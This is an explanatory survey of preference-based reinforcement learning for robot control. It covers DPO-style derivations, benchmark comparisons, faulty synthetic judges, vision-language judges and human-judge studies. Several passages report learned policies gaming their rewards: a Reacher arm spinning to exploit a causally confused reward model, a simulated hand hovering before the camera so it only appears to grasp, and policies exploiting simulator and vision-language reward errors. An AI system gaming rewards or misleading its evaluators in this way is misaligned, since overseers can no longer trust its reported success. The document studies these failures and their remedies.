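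The remedy takes about 20 lines of code. The program draws its questions only from recent trajectories and trains the policy on a mixture of recent experience and the full memory. When Hu and colleagues reserved 20% or 50% of the questions on locomotion tasks for older behaviour, in case it contained something valuable, the results got worse. The 2017 Pong player that learned only to avoid losing points had an extreme form of the same problem, because all its comparisons were of early play.

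Asking about recent behaviour still requires the machine to produce it, which can be slow or dangerous on real hardware. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a program that learns to predict how the machine moves, then shows the judge predicted trajectories. The program uses the same predictions to plan its actions. It picks the pairs of trajectories whose comparison should reveal most about the reward. It also keeps some of the poor plans it considered, because the best plans look so alike that a person might not be able to choose between them reliably.

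### Direct preference optimisation for text

All these methods learn a reward and then search for a policy that earns a lot of it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced for language models in 2023, removes the search. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the usual aim in training language models: to earn a high reward r without moving too far from a reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy under that aim has an exact formula:

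π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because that would mean scoring every possible answer.

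Turning the formula around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(score of winner − score of loser)))], where score = β × log(π / π_ref)

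Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gave two answers a probability of 0.2 each. If the policy now gives the winner 0.4 and the loser 0.1, their scores are 0.69 and −0.69, and the formula predicts that the judge chooses the winner 80% of the time. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities, without trial and error, until these predictions fit the judge's choices.

### The step that fails for machines

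A robot takes many actions in a segment, so the derivation has to work for a sequence. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, carry it out for text one token at a time. For the best policy, the score of a single step is

β × log(π(a given s) / π_ref(a given s)) = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

V is the value of a state, as in the theory of regret, with the penalty included. Adding up the steps cancels every value except those of the first and last states. Each state in between is the next state at one step and the current state at the following step, so its value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last state of a finished text has a value of zero, and both answers start from the same state, so the comparison again depends only on reward.

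When physics is uncertain, the values no longer cancel, because the formula for one step adds the average value of all the states that might come next, while the formula for the following step subtracts the value of the state that actually came next.

For example, suppose a gust of wind alone determines how a drone's flight ends. Half the time the gust carries the drone into calm air, where it then earns 10. Otherwise the gust carries it into rough air, where it earns 4. The starting state is worth 7, the average of the two. In both flights, the first step scores 0 + 7 − 7 = 0. The last step scores 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 in calm air and 4 + 0 − 4 = 0 in rough air. Both flights have a total score of 0, so the formula predicts that a judge is equally likely to choose either.

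A judge that adds up reward will almost always choose the flight that earned 10. Training on that choice makes the drone more likely to repeat what it did in calm air and less likely to repeat what it did in rough air, even though the difference in reward came from the air and not from the drone's actions.

The values at the beginning and end also fail to cancel when clips start in different states or stop before the task is over.

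### Contrastive preference learning

One way to repair the derivation is to assume that judges compare regret instead of summed reward, as *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does. Regret already averages over luck, so there are no leftover values to cancel.

The method also assumes that the best policy keeps some randomness in its actions, by an amount that a number α controls. Under that assumption, α × log π(a given s) equals the negative regret of action a. The policy's own probabilities therefore provide everything the Bradley-Terry model needs:

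score of a segment = α × sum of γ^t × log π(a_t given s_t)

loss = −log [exp(score of winner) / (exp(score of winner) + exp(λ × score of loser))]

In words, the policy should make the actions in the preferred segment more probable than those in the rejected one. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with λ set to 1, unlimited comparisons from a judge whose preferences follow regret lead to the best policy. The method also removes the undetectable constant that can keep a drone hovering, because adding a constant to the scores would stop the probabilities from summing to one.

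The parameter λ helps when data are limited. Suppose a machine has three possible actions and the judge has compared only the first two, choosing each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which would usually take the action that nobody has judged. With λ at 1, both policies have a loss of 0.69. With λ at 0.5 and α at 1, the losses are 0.88 and 1.43, so training favors the policy that stays with the actions the judge has compared.

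DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning in which each segment is one step long and both segments start in the same state. A version of contrastive preference learning with a reference policy replaces log π with log(π / π_ref), which gives it the same form as DPO applied to many steps. The difference is in how the judge is assumed to compare segments. If judges add up reward, the formula is right only when the result of each action is certain, but if they compare regret relative to the reference policy, it also holds when results are uncertain.

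### Inverse preference learning

Another repair keeps the assumption that judges add up reward and keeps the average over possible next states in the formula. In *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023), the program learns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking an action and continuing well afterwards. Any such Q implies a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of V(next state)

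The loss puts this implied reward into the ordinary comparison formula and adds a penalty:

loss = −log [exp(sum of r over winner) / (exp(sum of r over winner) + exp(sum of r over loser))] + λ × average of r²

The program alternates between reducing this loss and improving its estimate of V, then derives the policy from the results of both steps. This removes the reward network but keeps much of the machinery of reinforcement learning, so the method falls somewhere between the two families. The record of a segment also shows only the next state that followed, so the program has to estimate the average.

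The penalty keeps the implied rewards close to zero. Without it, the program could add a constant to every reward and fit the comparisons equally well, while Q kept growing. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty in a test with recorded human comparisons, the score on a hopping task fell from 74 to 10.

### Distance from the preferred motion

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, avoid both accounts of what the judge adds up. They ask how closely the policy would have copied each segment. At every state in the segment, the program measures the gap between the action the policy would take and the recorded action, then averages:

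d(segment) = average over steps of the expected distance between the policy's action and the recorded action

loss = −log [exp(−d(winner)) / (exp(−d(winner)) + exp(−λ × d(loser)))]

The policy should be closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. If λ were 1, moving away from both by the same amount would not increase the loss. A value below 1 penalises drifting away from all the recorded behaviour.

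The method also trains a separate network on the judge's answers to predict which of two whole segments the judge would prefer. This network does not give a reward to any single step. The method uses it to label a much larger set of recordings. An extra term makes the network rate two nearly identical segments of the same trajectory about equally. Without this term, the predictions could change sharply between segments that no person could tell apart.

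Because this formula contains no future states, uncertain physics doesn't harm it, but it also can't distinguish a small steering error on an open road from an equally small one beside a cliff, unless the judge's comparisons happen to reflect the difference.

### Results on the benchmarks

Most direct comparisons between the families date from 2023. They use fixed sets of recordings, so no method can generate new attempts during training and request feedback on the latest ones, as PEBBLE does.

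Hejna and Sadigh compared inverse preference learning with an ordinary reward model on five MetaWorld tasks. A synthetic judge answered between 500 and 4,000 questions per task. These are average scores over the five tasks:

| Comparisons per task | Reward model | Inverse preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 46 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 63 |

The gap at 2,000 comparisons comes mostly from one task, sliding a plate, where the reward model scored 24, down from 57 with 1,000. With 4,000 comparisons, the two methods were close on most tasks. Both opened a drawer almost every time and nearly always failed at an assembly task.

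Contrastive preference learning had a clearer lead. Hejna and colleagues tested it on six MetaWorld tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. With 10,000 comparisons of 64-step segments, it beat a reward model followed by reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks. When the policy worked from camera images, the two methods performed about equally, but contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

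It did even better when the judge compared every possible pair among 2,500 segments, which took about 3.1 million comparisons. A person who never contradicted herself could produce the same ranking by sorting but would still need roughly 25,000 comparisons.

This experiment favoured the direct method in a less obvious way, because the synthetic judge followed regret, as contrastive preference learning assumes, while the reward model assumed summed reward. Hejna and colleagues argue that regret should have made learning easier for the reward model too. Even so, the experiment can't show how the methods would compare if the judge behaved differently.

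An and colleagues used mainly human answers, only 100 to 500 per task. On running, hopping and walking, their method averaged 79, against 68 for the transformer reward model of Kim and colleagues. When a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to handle a pen, their method scored 76 and the transformer model 48. It also beat reinforcement learning with the true reward, which scored 53. An and colleagues suspect that learning values is difficult with so many joints to control. Their method also had the highest average when a synthetic judge gave the answers.

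Implementation details can matter more than the choice of algorithm family. Kim and colleagues reported a score of 12 for the standard reward model on one hopping task. Hejna and Sadigh later tuned the same kind of model carefully, also trained it on shorter pieces of each segment, and got a score of 70.

The 2023 results favour direct methods when the recordings are fixed and comparisons are plentiful. They are weaker evidence about a machine that is still practising, because contrastive preference learning learned only from old recordings in these tests, while a reward model can score new behaviour as soon as it appears.

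### Diffusion and flow policies

The policies in these experiments were mostly small networks that chose one action at a time. Many newer robot policies generate actions much as image generators produce pictures. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a usable action remains. A flow-matching policy learns a path that carries noise to an action. Both can represent several ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A simpler policy might average the two and hit the obstacle.

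These policies usually learn from demonstrations first, as language models learn from text before anyone collects comparisons. Direct methods are a natural next step because there is already a competent policy to improve. In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from the complicated two-stage planning of earlier diffusion work to methods that train the policy directly, often with the contrastive loss and a reference policy.

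Their own method uses that loss for both diffusion and flow policies, without a human judge or a reward formula. A program compares each attempt with a few expert demonstrations and measures how far it has progressed through the same stages in the same order. To find how much progress a segment made, the program subtracts the progress before the segment from the progress at its end, and it prefers the segment with the larger gain. If it added up the progress at every step instead, a robot that stood still near the end of the task would beat one that advanced quickly near the beginning. The program also checks each segment against several demonstrations and keeps the best match, so that a valid alternative technique isn't scored lower.

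On a set of long tasks for simulated robot arms, the method outperformed continued training on demonstrations. This shows that the contrastive loss can improve modern policies, but not whether a reward model would have improved them more. Luu and colleagues attribute the popularity of direct methods to their simplicity and efficiency. As of late 2026, the evidence supports choosing a direct method for those reasons more than for any general advantage in performance.

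### What the formula leaves out

No comparison is harder than another for a synthetic judge. It can distinguish a return of 5.01 from one of 5.00, and it uses the exact state of the machine instead of a video. This matters most for methods that choose which comparisons to request. PEBBLE, for example, selects pairs of clips that its reward model can't rank, and a person might not be able to rank them either. Tests with a synthetic judge can't show whether a person's answers to such questions would help or would just be guesses. Researchers can program a judge to make mistakes, but they have to decide in advance what kind.

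The formula also helps in ways that a real project couldn't copy. Both MetaWorld studies reported the best results reached during training, which the researchers could identify only because they could measure success. To create a judge that followed regret, Hejna and colleagues first trained another policy until it succeeded every time, and anyone who already had such a policy would not need the comparisons.

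The ranking of methods can also depend on whether a program or a person gives the answers. When An and colleagues replaced human judges with a program, one version of the transformer reward model did much worse, while another version and their own method performed about as before. They conclude that researchers should not treat synthetic and human answers as interchangeable.

The most serious limitation is that the formula may describe good movement poorly. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning could earn the maximum score on the standard walking task by moving on one leg. A synthetic judge using the same formula would have rated this gait highly. With 200 comparisons from people, the robot learned to walk on both legs. A program that judges by formula will also miss any faults that expert operators recognise but nobody has managed to write into the formula.

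## Simulation of faulty judges and faulty reward models

Human judges lose attention, press the wrong key and remember the end of a clip better than its beginning. A perfect synthetic judge has none of these faults, so researchers have also built synthetic judges with deliberate faults. In other experiments, the judge is perfect but the reward model is faulty, which is harder to notice.

### Judges with one fault each

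Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, programmed six judges that all consult the task's hidden reward formula. One always prefers the segment with the higher return. Each of the others departs from it in a single way:

- The mistaken judge gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however obvious the right one is.
- The noisy judge answers at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it is often wrong when the returns are close and almost never when they are far apart.
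- The short-sighted judge gives each time step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The skipping judge refuses to answer if both segments are bad, meaning that each earns less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in that many steps.
- The tie-calling judge rates two segments equal if their returns differ by less than the same threshold.

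Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers did the most damage. Metcalf and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with similar judges and published these scores, where 1 means that the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward:

| Judge | Walker, 1,000 comparisons | Four-legged robot, 2,000 | Arm pressing a button, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Mistaken | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
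| Noisy | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Short-sighted | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Skipping | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Tie-calling | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

The scores are averages over all of training, so a policy that learns slowly scores lower even if it ends up equally good. Unlike the original, the skipping judge in these runs discarded one pair in ten at random.

Performance on the four-legged robot fell by about 40% when one in ten of the judge's answers was wrong. *RIME* (2024) also identifies the mistaken judge as especially harmful. The Bradley-Terry loss is part of the reason. If the reward model is 99% sure of the right answer and the judge gives the wrong one, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.01 if the judge gives the right one. Wrong answers on the most obvious pairs therefore produce the largest false corrections.

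Christiano and colleagues allowed for judges' errors by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Lee and colleagues tried this with the mistaken judge on the walker, but it hardly helped. Metcalf and colleagues had more success with their own reward model, which also learns to predict the next state. On the four-legged robot, it raised the score from 0.56 to 1.0 with the noisy judge, but only from 0.55 to 0.70 with the mistaken one.

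In nearly all runs, PEBBLE scored at least as high with the tie-calling judge as with the perfect judge, though the gap was often smaller than the variation between runs. A project with human judges therefore has little reason to force a choice between two clips that look equally good.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of these judges may model a person exactly. The bigger problem is that human errors tend to follow a pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods for coping with wrong answers do well when every answer is equally likely to be flipped. But when the same camera angle always fools a judge, the wrong answers are consistent with each other, and more comparisons only reinforce them.

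### Accurate predictions and a useless policy

A reward model can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torque used.

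The 324 trajectories came from a policy that already did the task well, with 0% to 100% of its actions replaced by random ones to vary the quality. A perfect judge compared all 52,326 possible pairs, and the reward model learned from the judge's choices. On new pairs of the same kind, the model predicted the judge's choice 96.6% of the time.

A policy trained on this reward reached the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward. The failed policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. This behavior had a return of 45.0 under the reward model, compared with 3.4 for the policy that reached the target.

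The cause was irrelevant information in the reward model's inputs, namely the speed of each joint. In the recorded attempts, high speed happened to go with high reward slightly more often than not. Suppose the model learns to add 0.01 points per unit of speed. If the recorded speeds run from 0 to 5, this adds at most 0.05 points per step, too little to spoil many predictions. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 200 collects 2 points per step, which can easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The comparisons could not have exposed this error because no recorded attempt contained such a spin.

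Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanied good behaviour in the data rather than on what made the behaviour good. A policy trained with such a reward model can end up reward hacking. OpenAI's simulated robot hand exploited the judges' view of the scene by only appearing to grasp an object. In Reacher, the judge answered every question correctly, but the policy still exploited the reward model.

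Performance on Reacher improved almost in step with the number of irrelevant inputs that Tien and colleagues removed. Removing inputs requires someone to know which ones are irrelevant, and it doesn't always work. In another of their tasks, where a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to favour spoon positions further back, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which no one could sensibly remove.

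In one version of the feeding task, the judge's preferences depended on where the food went, but the reward model had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward also had no information about the food and succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the reward model's missing information rather than the policy's. The same failure could occur when an operator judges by sound or vibration that no sensor records.

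The other result concerns scratching an itch on a person's arm. A scratch requires touching the right place, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch and predicted 92.8% of comparisons correctly, but the policy succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts. More data and larger networks didn't help. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. An expert may similarly recognise a manoeuvre as a single thing, but if she can't define it, nobody can add an input indicating when it has occurred.

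The method did better on the running cheetah, whose true reward is almost entirely forward speed. With enough comparisons, the learned reward ranked policies roughly correctly.

Prediction accuracy also failed as a warning sign when the judge was unreliable. Some noisy judges produced reward models that were as accurate on new pairs as the perfect judge's model but led to far worse policies. One noisy judge gave wrong answers to fewer than 3% of pairs, and collecting more comparisons from it seemed to make the policy worse. Skipping was harmless with PEBBLE but damaging here, probably because Tien and colleagues fixed the recordings in advance, so evidence about bad behaviour was permanently lost when the judge skipped a pair of bad attempts.

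### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

One safeguard, used by both PEBBLE and Christiano and colleagues, is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and ask the judge about behaviour on which the models disagree. Lee and colleagues confirmed in B-Pref that this helps on the four-legged robot, even though the judge called more of the pairs chosen this way ties.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If fast joint movement correlates with success in the data, every model may learn to reward speed, and they may all score a spinning arm highly.

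The other safeguard is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. In principle, the first comparison between a spinning arm and one that reaches the target should correct Reacher's reward. Tien and colleagues tried this. They took ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the judge compare them with each other and with the old recordings, trained both networks a little further, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model still predicted the comparisons well, but the policy was still poor. They call the test preliminary. PEBBLE's results show that fresh comparisons can work when training uses them from the start, but adding them later to a reward that has already gone wrong may be less effective.

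Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour. They trained a network to distinguish the recorded attempts from new ones and subtracted a penalty for anything that looked new. The policy learned to exploit this network as well, and the results got worse.

### Repairing a simulator that the policy exploits

Many robots practise in a simulator that is a neural network trained on recorded motion. The simulator predicts poorly where recordings are scarce, and a policy can exploit these errors much as it exploits a faulty reward, for instance by passing through a simulated wall. The usual response is to penalise the policy for entering regions where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, which also stops it from discovering anything useful there.

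Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead correct the simulator using judgments of realism. Their method, RENEW, trains an ensemble of three simulators and finds the states where they disagree most. It generates several possible next states from each of these, collects a judgment of which is most realistic, and adjusts the simulators to make that outcome more probable. It then measures the disagreement again and collects new judgments.

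For mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, the original simulator predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised this to 97.2%, while the same number of comparisons from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. On a twenty-by-twenty grid the gap was smaller, with 94.9% for RENEW and 93.2% for random states. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the simulator, but comparisons from random states made it worse, apparently because training overwrote things it had already got right.

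Comparisons are an inefficient way to teach a simulator physics from scratch. A simulator trained only on comparisons needed about a million of them to match another trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

The evidence is also weakest for continuous motion. Two predictions in a maze often put the player in different squares, so one is plainly wrong, but in a continuous task they may differ by a fraction of a degree. On two continuous tasks, a car in a valley and a swinging double pendulum, choosing questions at random worked better than RENEW when training made many small updates. With fewer, larger updates, RENEW worked better than random choice, and its advantage was clear on the pendulum.

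A program with access to the true physics answered all the questions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect that people without special training could answer them too, but only for gross errors such as objects passing through walls. They measured the simulator's accuracy and disagreement but didn't train a policy in the repaired version to see whether the policy still exploited simulator errors.

### Asking a vision-language model

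A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can judge tasks that have no reward formula, and it doesn't get tired, so researchers increasingly use one in place of a human judge.

The simplest way to get a preference from a vision-language model is to have it compare final frames. *Robometer* (2026) describes how RL-VLM-F gives the model a task description and the last image from each of two attempts, then prompts it to choose the better one. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses whole videos to rank finished policies. The model first describes the behaviour in each video under fixed headings, then compares the descriptions and must pick a winner. The Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

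Other methods use a model's scores rather than its choices. The two often contradict each other, and *TrustRoboReward* (2026) finds that the choices match human judgement better.

The accuracy of the answers varies a great deal. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images per task, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task. A smaller open model reached 90% on two Minecraft tasks but was less reliable on other tasks. These were small or older models, and newer ones may do better.

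Some judging errors are unrelated to what the robot does. In a test on four robot-arm tasks, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) found that a model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although the better image was second only about half the time. A synthetic judge that makes random mistakes doesn't reproduce this kind of systematic error.

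Reward models judge attempts more accurately when they use the whole video and are trained for the task. Robometer, a reward model trained to compare complete videos, had 27% higher average accuracy than the final-frame method on pairs of attempts that differed in quality. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models against human-checked labels. The best overall was a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, trained for the purpose. Larger general models did well with some robots and scenes and badly with others.

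### Policies trained on a model's judgement

In its own experiments, *RoboReward* found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, both in simulation and on real robots. But accuracy guarantees less than this result suggests because, as in Reacher, training steers the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated arm that had to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The model often signaled success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

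Total failure of this kind is easy to see. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a subtler case. When a robot learned to open a drawer using Robometer as the reward model, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also acted on the wrong object more often. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had the same effect, which also appeared on a physical robot.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 for opening the drawer, 0.6 for pulling the wrong object and 0.1 for touching nothing. It always ranks success above failure. But a policy that mostly touches nothing can raise its score by doing either of the other two, so training increases both correct openings and wrong pulls. The two usual checks would still pass, because the reward model separates success from failure and success rises during training.

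*CriticHack* also offers a remedy that needs no human labels. A program redraws the images of each attempt, putting every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, and the reward model scores the attempt again. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures, but it relies on the instruction to name the right object, and nothing comparable identifies clumsiness.

Another protection is to limit what the model's judgement can change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps the true task reward and uses the vision-language model's choices only to estimate progress. The robot gains reward when the estimate rises and loses the same amount, apart from discounting, when it falls, so it can't accumulate reward by going back and forth. Even when the model's answers were close to guesses, returns didn't drop below those from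 the true reward alone, whereas with RL-VLM-F they did. The method needs a program that can recognise success, which rules out tasks where only an expert can recognise it.

*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of ways to ask a vision-language model for feedback. For each recorded attempt at a simulated surgical task, GPT-5.4 received a storyboard of seven pictures. It was asked which phase of the task the robot had reached, such as gripping or lifting a needle, and when the robot first reached it. The program then gave credit to the actions around that moment.

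Policies trained this way succeeded 75.2% of the time on average across five tasks, compared with 52.1% for an older kind of image-matching reward, 35.0% for pairwise comparisons and 27.9% for ratings of whole attempts. These gaps overstate the effect of changing the question. In a stricter test with the same model, pictures and learning method, asking about phase and timing beat asking for a score by 7.4 points. Most of the recorded attempts in the main tests also seem to have come from a policy already trained on a detailed hand-written reward.

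### What a general model misses

Liuchen and colleagues' method succeeds by putting the expert's knowledge into words, so someone has to list the phases of each task in order and write a rule for recognising each one by sight. Two attempts that lift the needle at the same moment get the same record, even if a surgeon would call one of them rough.

Vision-language models also seem weakest at the judgements that make up much of manual skill. *PRIMT* (2025) compared their answers with human experts' and found that the models were more accurate when two attempts looked more different. For attempts that differ mainly in timing, it proposed having a language model read a written record of the motion instead. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) found that several models agreed well with each other about simple tasks but less well about contact, stacking, soft objects and fine positioning.

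A final frame contains even less information, because a pilot who lands smoothly and one who bounces twice may leave the aircraft in the same spot on the runway. Like a person watching a screen, the model also can't detect force.

Luu and colleagues avoid vision-language judges because they are expensive and can invent details or fail on unfamiliar tasks. They use demonstrations instead, which keeps the expert involved but requires her to perform the task, not just recognise when someone else does it well.

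Nearly all of these tests count an answer as right if it identifies the attempt that succeeded or got further. An experienced operator is most useful when both attempts succeeded but one was flown, driven or stitched better. A model could score 100% on such a test without being able to tell which of two successful attempts was better.

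## Experiments with human judges of motion

Most experiments with human judges are small. Some also use a synthetic judge, so the headline number may come from a program's answers even when the video shows a machine that a person trained. This caution applies to a University of Zurich study of acrobatic drones.

### Teaching a drone to fly loops

Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a four-rotor drone to fly continuous powerloops, or vertical loops flown one after another (*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, 2025). They trained the control policy in a simulator. Its inputs were the drone's position, speed, orientation and rotation, and the policy's own previous command. Its outputs were the total thrust and the turning speed about each axis.

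The researchers also wrote a reward by hand. It adds points for speed along a circle and subtracts points for leaving the circle's vertical plane and for jerky commands. They trained an agent on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning to set a target score, and a synthetic judge used the same reward to compare 1.25-second clips.

Their method, REC, extends an updated version of the 2017 algorithm. It trains five reward models on the judge's answers and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The average of the five predictions gives the expected return of a clip, and their spread gives a standard deviation. REC then replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

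P(judge prefers A) = Φ((mean return of A − mean return of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. Suppose the mean returns are 3 for clip A and 2 for the other clip. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, however uncertain the reward models' estimates are. REC gives A a 92% chance if the spread is 0.5 for both clips, but only 64% if it is 2. A surprising answer therefore causes a smaller correction when the estimates are uncertain.

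REC also gives the policy a random bonus that tends to be larger where the models disagree, which encourages it to explore there. Before each round of retraining, REC resets the model that did worst at predicting the newest answers.

With 1,000 answers from the synthetic judge and none from people, REC's best policies averaged 382 points under the handwritten reward, compared with 239 for the older method and 432 for training on the reward itself. The study's headline figures, 88.4% of the target for REC and 55.2% for the older method, come from these averages.

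Each average covers three runs, which varied a lot. The target of 432 has a standard deviation of 191, so the gap between the two methods is more informative than the exact percentages. It is also hard to tell which change helped. The new formula raised the drone's score from 239 to 281, adding the bonus lowered it to 154, and adding the resets raised it to 382. Merk and colleagues credit the formula and the bonus with the largest gains, which fits their results on a simulated walker but not on the drone.

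An earlier version of the study was titled *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*. Its introduction described the drone as learning "using only human preference feedback", a few sentences after giving the 88.4% figure. The newer version keeps the main figures but drops "Human" from the title and describes the judge as human or synthetic.

### The run with a human judge

In a separate run, one person compared 1,064 pairs of clips, answering "can't tell" for 64 and giving 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person also picked which version of the policy to keep, since there was no trusted score to choose by.

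The resulting policy flew powerloops in the simulator and then, with no further training, on a real 220-gram drone. The real flights are weaker evidence for REC than the simulated scores, because all four policies tested on the drone could fly the loops, including one from the older method that had reached only 55.2% of the target. A more interesting result is that the drone learned a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, with no hand-written reward. The researchers used the same training settings as for the powerloop.

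The human answers also allowed a test of the handwritten reward. For each pair, Merk and colleagues checked whether the person had chosen the clip that the formula scored higher:

| | Person chose the first clip | Person chose the second clip | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula favoured the first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula favoured the second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Leaving out ties, they agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Tossing a coin would give about 50%.

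The judge had also designed the formula, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities observers value, such as smoothness, timing and overall impression, because people judge a manoeuvre as a whole. If so, this is a small example of tacit skill, since the judge had tried to write down what a good loop is but kept choosing loops that the formula ranked lower.

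There are other possible explanations, though. The formula penalises jerky commands, but a person watching a video sees only where the drone goes. The formula also doesn't allow ties, so a trivial difference in score counts as a full preference. The program selected some pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and these may have been hard for the person too. The study also doesn't report how often the judge would have given the same answer twice. The 60.7% therefore measures how far one person and one formula differed on a difficult set of clips, not the general accuracy of handwritten rewards.

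The successful flights suggest that the disagreements were more than careless mistakes. If the formula had been right every time, about 39% of the person's choices would have been wrong, and in the B-Pref simulations a much lower rate of wrong answers did serious damage.

### What the camera hides

Merk and colleagues note that how people judge flight depends on their viewpoint. An extreme example of viewpoint affecting judgement came in 2017, when a simulated hand fooled OpenAI's judges by hovering between the camera and the object.

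A hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look almost the same from a single camera. A majority vote among several people would not have revealed the problem, because they would all have seen the same picture. OpenAI solved it by drawing lines in the scene, but only after someone noticed that the hand was not holding anything.

A second camera would also have helped. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built a labelling tool that shows each key moment from a suitable angle. It uses a front view to show how high an object was lifted and a view from above to show how close it came to the edge of the table.

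Before building it, they asked 12 people to each compare 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. They then played back recordings of the sessions and asked each person what they had been thinking. One participant hadn't noticed the can bump against the table. Several said they would consider contact force or power use if they could, but neither is visible in a video.

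People also worked out their standards while judging. One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up. After he saw the robot pick up a fallen can, he cared less about collisions. His earlier answers remained in the data, so a reward model would have had to fit both standards.

### How reliable lay judges are

Lyu and colleagues then tested their tool on 42 other people, most of whom knew little about robotics. Half used the tool, and half used a plain interface that showed two videos side by side. The tool adds buttons for jumping to key moments and charts of any measurement where an attempt was unusual. It also starts with pairs that cover a wide range of behaviour, so people can settle on their standards early.

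Each participant compared 105 pairs and, without being told, judged ten of them a second time. Every attempt in the study had succeeded, so participants had to judge how well the robot did the task rather than whether it succeeded.

People gave the same answer the second time in 79% of cases with the plain interface and 89% with the new tool, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0046). But the tool changed several things at once, including adding messages that praised consistent answers and suggested a rest after inconsistent ones, so the effect of each change is unknown.

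These figures imply a limit on how well any reward model can predict a person's answers. If slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, 79% consistency means that roughly 12% of answers are slips, so even a perfect model of what the person wants would match only about 88% of the answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people get 5% of even the most obvious pairs wrong, which would make them about 90% consistent on those pairs. The people using the new tool were nearly that consistent on ordinary pairs.

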